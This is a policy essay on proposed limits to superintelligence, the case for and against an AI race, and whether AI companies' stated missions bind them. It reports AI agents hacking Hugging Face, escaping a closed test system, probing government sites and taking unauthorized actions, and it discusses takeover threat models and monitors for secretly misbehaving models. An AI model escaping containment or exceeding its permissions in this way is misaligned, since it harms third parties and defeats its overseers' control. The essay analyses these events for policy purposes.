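Each lab tests on its own private code, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI may not mean the same thing as 0.76 at Anthropic. Davidmanheim adds that the labs split text into tokens differently, and that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Suppose two models each give the word "unsafe" a probability of 0.25. The first treats it as one token and gets a log-perplexity of 1.39. The second splits it into "un" and "safe", gives each part a probability of 0.5, and gets 0.69 per token. The models predict the word equally well, but the second model's score would fall in the range that worries Pachocki.

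Labs can fix the problem with tokens by scoring predictions per character. They could also use one shared test, though they would have to keep it out of every model's training data, perhaps by leaving it with an outside evaluator.

Kaplan's deeper objection is that perplexity doesn't account for what happens after pretraining, a model's initial training on text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for outputs that score well on tasks. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit on perplexity would have treated the two models as equals. It would also encourage labs to stop pretraining just short of the limit and do more reinforcement learning, which Anthropic warns "may be a more dangerous path".

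Labs could game the measure too. Under a limit, a lab would gain by making its model look worse than it is, for example by choosing harder code for the test, whereas on an ordinary benchmark it gains by making the model look better. This is a strong reason not to let labs assess their own models.

These objections count against using perplexity alone, which Pachocki did not propose. His plan allows for other measurements, and Newsroom America reports that Anthropic wants to compare progress on several measures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. The labs' disagreement is therefore mostly about engineering. The 1963 treaty suggests that such a disagreement still matters a great deal, since governments left out the tests they couldn't agree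 on how to check.

### Limits relative to people

Altman and Brockman generalized Pachocki's idea in their essay of 30 November. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and they want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

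Altman and Brockman want competition to continue within limits. According to OpenAI, commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. The limits would apply to everyone, so that a cautious lab would not fall behind a careless one. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

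Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called OpenAI's principles "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that moves only when developers meet a condition still holds them back until they meet it. But it is a fair description of the proposal so far. Constantin notes that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen if developers broke the rules.

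Anthropic's proposals could fill one of these gaps. Kaplan's post calls for evaluators who work inside the labs, which was also the first of Amodei's three steps in September. OpenAI has offered a kind of limit and Anthropic has offered a way to check compliance, but neither has offered a penalty for crossing it. Whether companies keep such promises is a separate question, and past pledges provide some evidence on it.

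### A limit on speed

Amodei's November outline for legislation covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. In September, he had asked companies in democratic countries to coordinate on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".

A speed limit is easier to accept than a stopping point for anyone who fears that a stop would never end, but it gives less protection if safety research takes longer than expected. Suppose the best models have a log-perplexity of 0.76. A stopping point at 0.70 would hold developers there until they had better monitors, whether that took two months or ten years. A speed limit of 0.03 a year, about a fifth of the recent pace, would let them reach 0.70 after two years and continue past it, even if nobody had built the monitors.

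Amodei is betting that a delay of a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would be enough. He thinks it could greatly reduce the danger if researchers use the time to make models safer. Without the delay, he fears that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months of his September essay. His idea of pacing also requires outside evaluators to confirm that companies have made their models safe.

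In November Amodei added a different kind of limit. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is the most drastic commitment in any of the proposals and also the least specific, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe and sets no test that could change their minds.

### When should a limit be lifted?

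The main objection to agreeing only on limits is that nobody can decide when to move past a limit without some idea of where AI should lead. Even if every leading developer accepted a stopping point, they would eventually have to make that decision.

Supporters of limits can reply that safety conditions are enough. A hospital ends a patient's isolation when the infection has cleared, and the doctors don't need an opinion on what the patient should do next. Pachocki's milestone could work the same way. Researchers could train some models to misbehave secretly, then count how many a new monitor catches, and they would get the same count whether they were socialists or libertarians.

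This is a good reply for the first limit, because people with almost any goal for AI have reason to want monitors that work. It is less convincing once someone has to say how good the monitors must be. Suppose the remaining chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is one in a thousand. With eight billion people alive, that is eight million expected deaths. If 60 million people die each year and superintelligence would save them all, as in the earlier example of the Contemporaries, about as many people would die during a seven-week delay. Two people who agree on every fact about the monitors could therefore still disagree about lifting the limit. Someone who thinks AI is for saving people alive today should accept the risk if removing it would take longer than seven weeks, while someone who cares mainly about future generations should wait years to reduce it further.

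People also have to decide which harms count. The Paris signatories focus on misuse, such as cyberattacks, and on loss of control. The Statement on Superintelligence adds economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity. A superintelligence that did every paid job and obeyed people perfectly might satisfy the Paris signatories' conditions but not the Statement's. Some people would welcome that world and others would consider it a disaster, and better monitoring wouldn't settle which of them was right.

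The question of ends is hardest to avoid in deciding how far AI should exceed people. If monitors worked perfectly at every level of capability, developers could show sufficient safeguards at each threshold, and Altman and Brockman's limits would keep loosening forever. Someone who objected would need a reason other than safety, such as wanting human scientists to keep making important discoveries or voters to understand the reasons behind government decisions. Someone else might gladly give up both for a cure for every disease.

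Perplexity can't settle this either. It compares models with one another, and a log-perplexity of 0.70 has no obvious human equivalent. Even if it had one, developers would still need to choose whether to compare AI with an average adult, the best expert in each field, or a team of experts with AI tools. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They are right that the choice isn't theirs, but a limit that depends on society's decision needs a procedure for reaching that decision.

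A coalition that has agreed only on limits may split just as the conditions for lifting them are nearly met. Signatories who never wanted superintelligence would have a reason to keep asking for more evidence of safety, and those who were eager for it would have a reason to accept less. Both could present a dispute about ends as a dispute about evidence. It would still be better to have that argument after researchers have built good monitors.

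The parties could make the split less damaging by agreeing in advance that scientists would judge whether developers had met the safety conditions, and that a public vote or a legislature would then decide whether to go further. The Statement on Superintelligence has roughly this structure, since its ban would stay in place until there was both scientific consensus and public support. But voters deciding whether to support superintelligence would want to know what it was for.

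## The case for getting there first, or for setting no common goal

Some people think governments shouldn't try to agree on where advanced AI should lead. One group believes whichever country leads in AI will decide what it is for, so anyone who cares about the answer has to get there first. Another believes nobody can know in advance what such a general technology is good for, and that people will find out by trying it in many ways. American policy combines the two views, although they rest on different premises and can support opposite policies.

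### Why the leader might decide

On this view, a country has to move fast on AI to achieve any other goal, including safety. A country that builds the best models and sells the chips they run on can choose who gets access and on what terms, and can insist on safety rules when others want its technology. If it falls behind, everyone may ignore its principles, however good they are.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a version of this argument: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and reap the economic and military benefits. In the foreword, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan aims to achieve this mainly by cutting regulation, speeding up data centre construction, and getting allies to build on American technology.

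Trump took the same line at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He rejected international oversight of AI as a "globalist scheme" and said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*). Kratsios also offered allies a share of the benefits (quoted in Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Sharing the benefits makes a country's lead in AI easier to accept, but its allies would still depend on its goodwill.

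President Macron responded to that dependence by telling the UN General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and models, and that France would take part in the frontier race (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, reports that Macron proposed pooling money and computing to build an open-source frontier model, so that no country need become a vassal of a great power. In December, eight European groups, including Mistral AI, Airbus and BMW, agreed in Paris to collaborate to "win the AI race". Their projects may yield up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). Macron's goal is more modest than winning the race, since Europe could avoid dependence by staying close to the leaders without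 overtaking them.

### What the racing argument needs

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the argument for racing in *Against racing to AGI* to attack it. They define AGI as AI agents at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They identify four assumptions behind racing. The argument also needs a fifth, that racing improves one's odds, which they don't list but spend much of the paper disputing.

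| Premise | What it needs | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is feasible soon | Developers can build it within years | None here: the paper grants this |
| AGI gives a decisive advantage | The winner gets far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, and controls its own systems | Rivals can copy, steal or sabotage |
| A rival is racing | The rival wants AGI first and would keep going if others slowed down | Racing may be what provokes the rival |
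| The rival's victory would be much worse | The difference is large enough to justify running extra risks | A catastrophe might be worse than losing |
| Racing improves one's odds | Speed adds more to the chance of winning than it costs in safety | The rival speeds up too |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive advantage may depend more on the size of a country's lead than on reaching a level of AI that beats everything below it, as people who expect such an advantage often imagine. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Large leads are also hard to keep, because followers can train their models on a leader's outputs or steal the model itself. AI companies generally reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can hold off the best-resourced states. A country that feared defeat might also sabotage or bomb its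 rival's data centres.

Supporters of racing can reply that recursive self-improvement could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one before anyone else reacts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress also makes it more likely that nobody controls the result, in which case no country has won. This is a strong answer to hopes of domination but a weaker one to the White House's claim about standards, since a country can shape technical standards with a fairly small lead. But if only standards are at stake, losing is less terrible, and a government has less reason to risk a catastrophe to avoid it.

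The evidence that China is racing is mixed. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, found no evidence in Chinese rhetoric or investment that China was racing to build AGI. In September 2026 China was open to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position. Days later the two presidents agreed to hold talks on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, though it isn't clear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

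None of this would reassure someone committed to racing, because a government that was secretly racing would also say agreeable things at the UN. China, like the United States, stayed out of the Call for Control. Spending on chips and data centres is better evidence of whether a country is racing than speeches are. But American statements affect what China does. An official in Beijing who reads that Washington wants "unchallenged" dominance has a good reason to recommend racing, even if nobody there had planned to.

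### Does racing improve the odds?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't dispute that a rival's victory could be much worse. An authoritarian state with a decisive advantage might end free elections wherever it ruled. But that danger justifies racing only if racing makes losing much less likely.

In an invented example, a country values its own victory at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. Without racing, it has a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe and, if there is no catastrophe, an even chance of beating its rival. Racing raises the risk of catastrophe to 15 per cent and the chance of winning, if there is no catastrophe, to 70 per cent. Racing is then worthwhile if the country values its rival's victory at less than about 0.55. If the rival responds by speeding up, so that the chance of winning rises only to 55 per cent, racing is worthwhile only if the country considers its rival's victory worse than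 the catastrophe.

The paper gives several reasons to expect the added risk to be large. It lists five kinds of catastrophe:

- misaligned AI taking over
- people misusing AI that obeys them
- a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI
- a series of disruptions that together break society
- a gradual transfer of power to machines

Technical work on alignment (getting AI to act as its designers or users intend) would by itself remove only the first. The others depend partly on laws, treaties and institutions, which don't develop faster just because AI does. AI could also make nuclear war more likely by helping a country find its enemy's submarines, since a state that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early.

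Racing also shortens the time available for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers might have six months instead of a year to study or use the best available model before a more capable one arrives. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced models to make progress at all. That is a fair argument for building them, but a test that reveals a danger is of little use to a country that believes it must keep going.

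Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case as a game between two countries. The table gives one country's payoff in each outcome. The numbers show only which outcomes that country prefers.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
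| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that this is no longer true by the third row, but only because racing and holding back are equally good if the rival holds back. Racing is still better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. The case against racing therefore depends on the final step, in which cooperation makes mutual restraint better than winning alone. Even then, restraint is the better choice only for a country that expects its rival to hold back too.

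The paper is least developed on enforcement. Cooperation needs ways to check compliance and punish cheating, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that there are few concrete proposals for this. They also consider deterrence, in which each side threatens to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead, but they worry that it could end in missile strikes on data centres. They show that racing is much more dangerous than its supporters admit, but a government with no prospect of an enforceable agreement could accept most of their argument and still race.

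### Do the racers name the same finish line?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a clear end point, which is why there is no such thing as a GDP race. Official strategies from 2025 describe quite different end points.

| Strategy | Stated purpose | Signs of success |
|---|---|---|
| United States: AI Action Plan, July | Global dominance, leading to human flourishing, competitiveness and national security | The most powerful systems, the largest ecosystem, and American AI as the world's "gold standard" |
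| China: State Council opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, August | Spread AI through industry, daily life and government in support of socialist modernisation | Adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030 |
| European Union: AI Continent Action Plan, April | Make Europe a global leader in trustworthy AI that benefits people and the economy | Up to five very large computing centres for AI, and at least triple the data-centre capacity in five to seven years |

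The United States aims to dominate AI, which requires other countries to be behind. China could meet its adoption target of putting AI agents in nine out of ten workplaces whether or not American models were better, so both countries could succeed by their own measures. Europe also wants to lead, but its most concrete targets concern its own capacity.

Statements from 2026 differ in a similar way. In June the US government presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity, and the State Department's Jacob Helberg argued that governments should not see AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). In September China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council to give development and security equal weight and to steer AI towards benefiting humanity, according to Xinhua. The European Commission joined the Call for Control, which demands that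 AI remain under human direction.

This comparison weakens the claim that everyone is in the same race, but it doesn't show that China doesn't want to lead. China's 2017 AI plan aimed to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and no published strategy would reveal a secret military project. Some of the competition is also real, however the documents describe it. The American plan includes tighter controls on chip exports and efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and in both areas one side's gain is largely the other's loss.

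### Why nobody might need to choose

Although the Action Plan is about winning a race, the White House identifies slow adoption as the main bottleneck, especially in large organisations and in fields such as healthcare, and doubts that better models are what is missing. The plan's online summary adds that growth and new jobs ultimately come from the uses of technology. If so, finding good uses may matter more than reaching some capability first, and no ministry knows all the good uses.

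The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge an economy needs is about particular times and places, and is scattered among millions of people. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. A planner would have to gather all this knowledge first, and it would be out of date by the time the plan was ready.

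Much the same applies to choosing a purpose for AI. A nurse knows which forms waste her ward's time, and a farmer knows which field floods. They may not be able to explain everything they know, but they can try a tool and stop paying for it if it doesn't help. Experts often guess wrong about new inventions. When Thomas Edison listed uses for his phonograph in 1878, he put dictation first and music further down, so a government that followed the best expert advice would have made it an office machine.

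Hayek accepted laws that banned poisonous substances or capped working hours, because such laws apply to everyone and still let people choose their own aims. His followers can therefore oppose a common goal for AI and still support safety rules.

This approach looks safer if AI transforms society slowly, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the change will take decades, as it did with electricity. After a method is invented, companies must build products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. These delays give society time to notice mistakes, so they want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to cope with many possible problems. They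 also favour regulation and want people to stay in control of AI, so their position only partly supports having no common goal at all.

They have since clarified that by "normal" they don't mean trivial or predictable. In November 2025 they wrote a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* with Kokotajlo and other forecasters from the AI Futures Project. Both sides agreed that AI able to do almost everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that governments should watch for secret, rapid recursive self-improvement. This concession matters because it makes the case for leaving AI's purpose to trial and error depend on the forecast that such AI won't arrive soon.

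Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI would far outperform skilled people at relatively few tasks looks too cautious now that models solve open mathematical problems. Their point about adoption has held up better, since a model's ability to prove theorems doesn't by itself change how organisations such as hospitals work.

Trial and error also works only if people can survive the errors and those who cause them pay for the damage. The errors can harm others who never agreed to take part, as when OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Zuckerberg's point about liability is a good answer only when the company has enough money to cover the damage.

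Markets have a second weakness as a way of choosing goals, which is that people with more money get more say. Markets also reward what people buy, which may not be what those people would choose on reflection, as with Lehman's example of the flattering companion app. And although millions of people experiment with ways to use AI, a handful of companies build the frontier models and decide what those models refuse to do.

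Helberg wants governments to create conditions for entrepreneurs to build and researchers to discover. But a government that is also trying to win a race will want to direct them, and any government that spends billions on AI helps to decide what AI is for, whatever it thinks about markets. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. A secret state project with one objective is close to the kind of central plan that Hayek opposed. Even the Action Plan, which leaves most uses to private companies, tells federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

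### What would count against each view

The racing view would be hard to defend if countries without the best models regularly decided how people use AI. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urges every country to shut companies out of its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. If several large markets did this and American labs changed their models to comply, the leading country would not have had the final say. The case for racing would also be weaker if China kept pace no matter how much faster the United States went, or if it matched an American slowdown that both sides could verify. A Chinese refusal to match such a slowdown would be good evidence for racing, but neither government has tested this.

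A single trial that did damage nobody could repair or pay for would most weaken the case for setting no common goal. Less dramatic evidence could also weaken it. If hospitals, courts and schools handed most of their work to AI within two or three years, society would not have the decades to adapt that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. And if surveys repeatedly showed that people regretted the AI products they used most, people's separate choices would be leading to an outcome that few of them wanted.

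## Do stated missions bind the organisations that state them?

A common goal for AI matters only if the people who agree to it act on it. We can test whether companies do this by looking at their mission statements, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published goals that can conflict with making money. A mission binds a company if someone outside its management can enforce it, or if the company follows it even when doing so is expensive.

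### How OpenAI rewrote its mission

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders said they wanted to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI adopted a shorter mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

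In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. This promise is much more specific than the mission because it includes an action and a rough threshold. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was, and it would have strong commercial reasons to decide that the promise didn't apply.

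OpenAI has not publicly invoked the promise. In a 2026 statement of the company's aims, Altman wrote that he wants everyone to have "an excellent life" and emphasised getting AI to as many people as possible. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* points out that this probably requires OpenAI to compete harder than it already does.

OpenAI's tax filings show smaller changes. American non-profits describe their mission in these filings every year. In its first one, OpenAI said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly, but it soon dropped that line. In its filings for 2022 and 2023, it said it aimed to build AGI that "safely benefits humanity", still without needing to make a financial return. In its filing for 2024, it left out both "safely" and the clause about money.

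The loss of "safely", which critics concentrated on, is weak evidence that OpenAI's intentions changed. The new wording matches the charter's mission sentence, which never contained the word, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) repeats that sentence in a post about safety measures. The clause about money is more revealing, because it stayed in the filings for years after it stopped describing the business. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and promised its first investors up to 100 times their investment.

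### Who can hold OpenAI to it

Until 2025 the board of OpenAI's non-profit controlled the company and owed its main duty to humanity. In November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The episode showed that a board with full legal control could lose to employees, many of whom held a financial stake in the company. It wasn't a direct test of whether the mission was binding, because the directors never accused Altman of betraying it.

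State attorneys general have more durable power, because they supervise charities. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI turn its business into a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. In return, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
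- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.
- On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The company must warn the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

These conditions give the mission more legal force than it had as a sentence in a charter. They are strongest on safety. Outside safety, the mission's vague wording would make a breach hard to prove. Neither attorney general has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the conditions.

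Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, tried to enforce the mission in court, alleging that the company had broken a charitable trust by putting profit first. Deseret News (2026) reports that he sought $150 billion in damages, and the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* adds that he wanted Altman removed from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

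On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took two hours to reject Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI. It found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, and the judge dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. A decision on that question could have been a landmark ruling (Daily Journal, *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved*, 2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk's lawyer promised an appeal (Michigan Public, 2026).

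The defence also argued that Musk's donations were not specific enough to create a charitable trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Specificity is also the first thing to check in a goal. A donor can show that nobody built a named laboratory, but would have much more trouble showing what a recipient failed to do with money given for AI that benefits humanity. OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out that the non-profit's stake in the business was worth roughly $200 billion. That money could do a lot of good, but the size of the stake doesn't show whether AGI will benefit everyone.

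### Anthropic's trust and Google's principles

Anthropic has been a public-benefit corporation since former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to weigh that purpose properly. In a private company, they need to own at least 2 per cent of the shares, which would cost $20 billion if the company were worth $1 trillion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough.

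Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, which raised $81 billion, let many more people sue. It probably didn't make the mission much safer, because most of them bought their shares to make money, and members of the public who don't own shares still have no claim.

Anthropic's more unusual safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees own no shares in the company, which gave them the right to choose a majority of its directors over time. They have appointed several, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, but there is no public case of them overruling management to protect the mission. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

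A stock market listing makes this exception more important, since new shareholders may care less about the mission than early backers did. In August 2026 the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported, alongside 刘's *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), that Anthropic planned to give its founders shares with extra votes, which would work with the trust to resist market pressure. Founders can use such shares to protect the mission from investors, but the shares don't stop the founders from departing from it themselves.

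Google made a different kind of commitment, and its employees enforced it. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

In February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that governments and companies sharing their values should work together to support national security. The revised principles still refer to international law and human rights. Nobody outside Google could block the change, and this time employees' objections did not reverse it. The original list was clearer than most missions, which made it easy to see when Google abandoned it but did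 not prevent Google from doing so.

### The pauses of 2026

If outsiders can rarely enforce a company's mission, what the company gives up voluntarily is better evidence of whether the mission binds it. OpenAI and Anthropic reported four main interruptions to their work between July and November 2026.

| Company and start | What it stopped | Length | Stated reason | What outsiders could confirm |
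|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, late July | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run stayed on hold | The Hugging Face attack and signs that its Astra model was dangerously good at hacking | The attack itself |
| Anthropic, after incidents disclosed in July | Outside hacking tests, and riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks for the training, longer in some cases | Time to improve monitoring and isolate its test systems | Some of the incidents |
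| OpenAI, September | Training of its most advanced models | No end date announced | An agent had reached a public chatbot from a closed test system | Signs of other attacks at about the same time |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | A higher standard of security and alignment | Very little so far |

Outsiders can't say how much the pauses cost. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it monitored. Experts estimated that investigating the Hugging Face attack used between $4 million and $15 million of computing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Even the higher figure is about 0.1 per cent of the $12.3 billion operating loss that 刘 gives for OpenAI's second quarter. The lost time mattered more than the money, but Altman still expected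 to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones.

Anthropic's November delay looks like a bigger sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week pause would use up nearly half its lead. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve future ones. This is a smaller sacrifice, and *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) notes that Amodei had previously called for 60 days.

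### Was it the mission?

A written rule partly explains OpenAI's first pause. The company's Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, committed it to pausing development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached that level in hacking, and it slowed the model's development as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

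The rule probably doesn't explain the two-week pause, though. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start of that pause to late July, before OpenAI had reached this conclusion about Astra. The Hugging Face attack is a more likely cause, while the framework better explains the longer hold on Astra. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may be stricter, but a company that writes its own rule can also loosen it once following it becomes expensive.

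Other explanations are less flattering. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom. He thought OpenAI was making a real effort but would have lost more researchers without a pause, after several senior safety staff had already left. 刘 reports suspicions that a lab could cite safety as the reason for pausing a training run that was going badly, because outsiders can't tell which reason is true. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes two companies competing to look attentive to safety while preparing to go public. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that lawmakers were pressing AI labs to slow down.

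The first three interruptions are weak evidence that the mission was binding, because they followed security failures. A company with no mission would also have reasons to stop if its software attacked strangers, including lawsuits, embarrassment and the risk of a worse attack. OpenAI's September pause fits this explanation well. Its agent had escaped despite the August improvements, and the company said it would resume only after fixing the gap and testing the system further.

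Anthropic's record that summer is mixed. In mid-August it argued that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its safeguards. About two weeks later it revealed that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that it also moved about 150 product engineers, who had to meet security targets before returning to their old jobs, to security, reliability and privacy work. Nolan dates the start of these moves to April, before the July incidents came to light, so the reassignment is better evidence of a longer-term priority than the pause.

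The November delay is the best evidence that a stated mission can bind a company because, according to Amodei, no incident caused it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". It is also the hardest evidence to check. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was now using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a trick.

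Amodei is less likely to have invented the delay entirely because he announced it eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and a listed company that lies to investors about its plans risks being sued. But he could have described an ordinary gap between training runs in flattering terms without lying outright.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Neither has offered to slow down indefinitely while its rivals continue. In September, the only step Amodei committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting outside evaluators. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, observes that his proposed limits on progress depended on the whole industry. A temporary delay is consistent with a company that cares about its mission but won't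 give up its place among the leaders for it.

Amodei argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it little choice. This seems fairer than assuming that the mission always determines what the company does or that it has no effect.

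Amodei also describes how a mission could influence a company without legal force. When new recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a mission binds a company partly because the company needs employees who believe in it. But employees can also use the company's need for them to defend their chief executive against the board responsible for the mission, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

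### What psychology says about goals

Research on goals helps to explain why OpenAI's threshold for Astra had more visible effects than the company's mission. In a 2002 review of 35 years of research, the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham concluded that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than when told to do their best. In the meta-analyses they reviewed, the difference ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations. If performance is normally distributed, the average person with such a goal would do better than about 66 to 79 per cent of people told to do their best.

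In one of Latham's early studies, drivers who hauled logs had been loading their lorries to about 60 per cent of the legal weight. After researchers gave them a goal of 94 per cent, loads rose to about 90 per cent within a few months, with no increase in pay.

A mission to "benefit all of humanity" is like an instruction to do one's best. A rule to stop work when a model reaches a stated level of risk is more specific. But Locke and Latham found that goals work best when people are committed to them, are able to reach them and get feedback on their progress. An AI company may lack all three, because its leaders also want revenue, nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable model is safe, and evidence of success may arrive too late.

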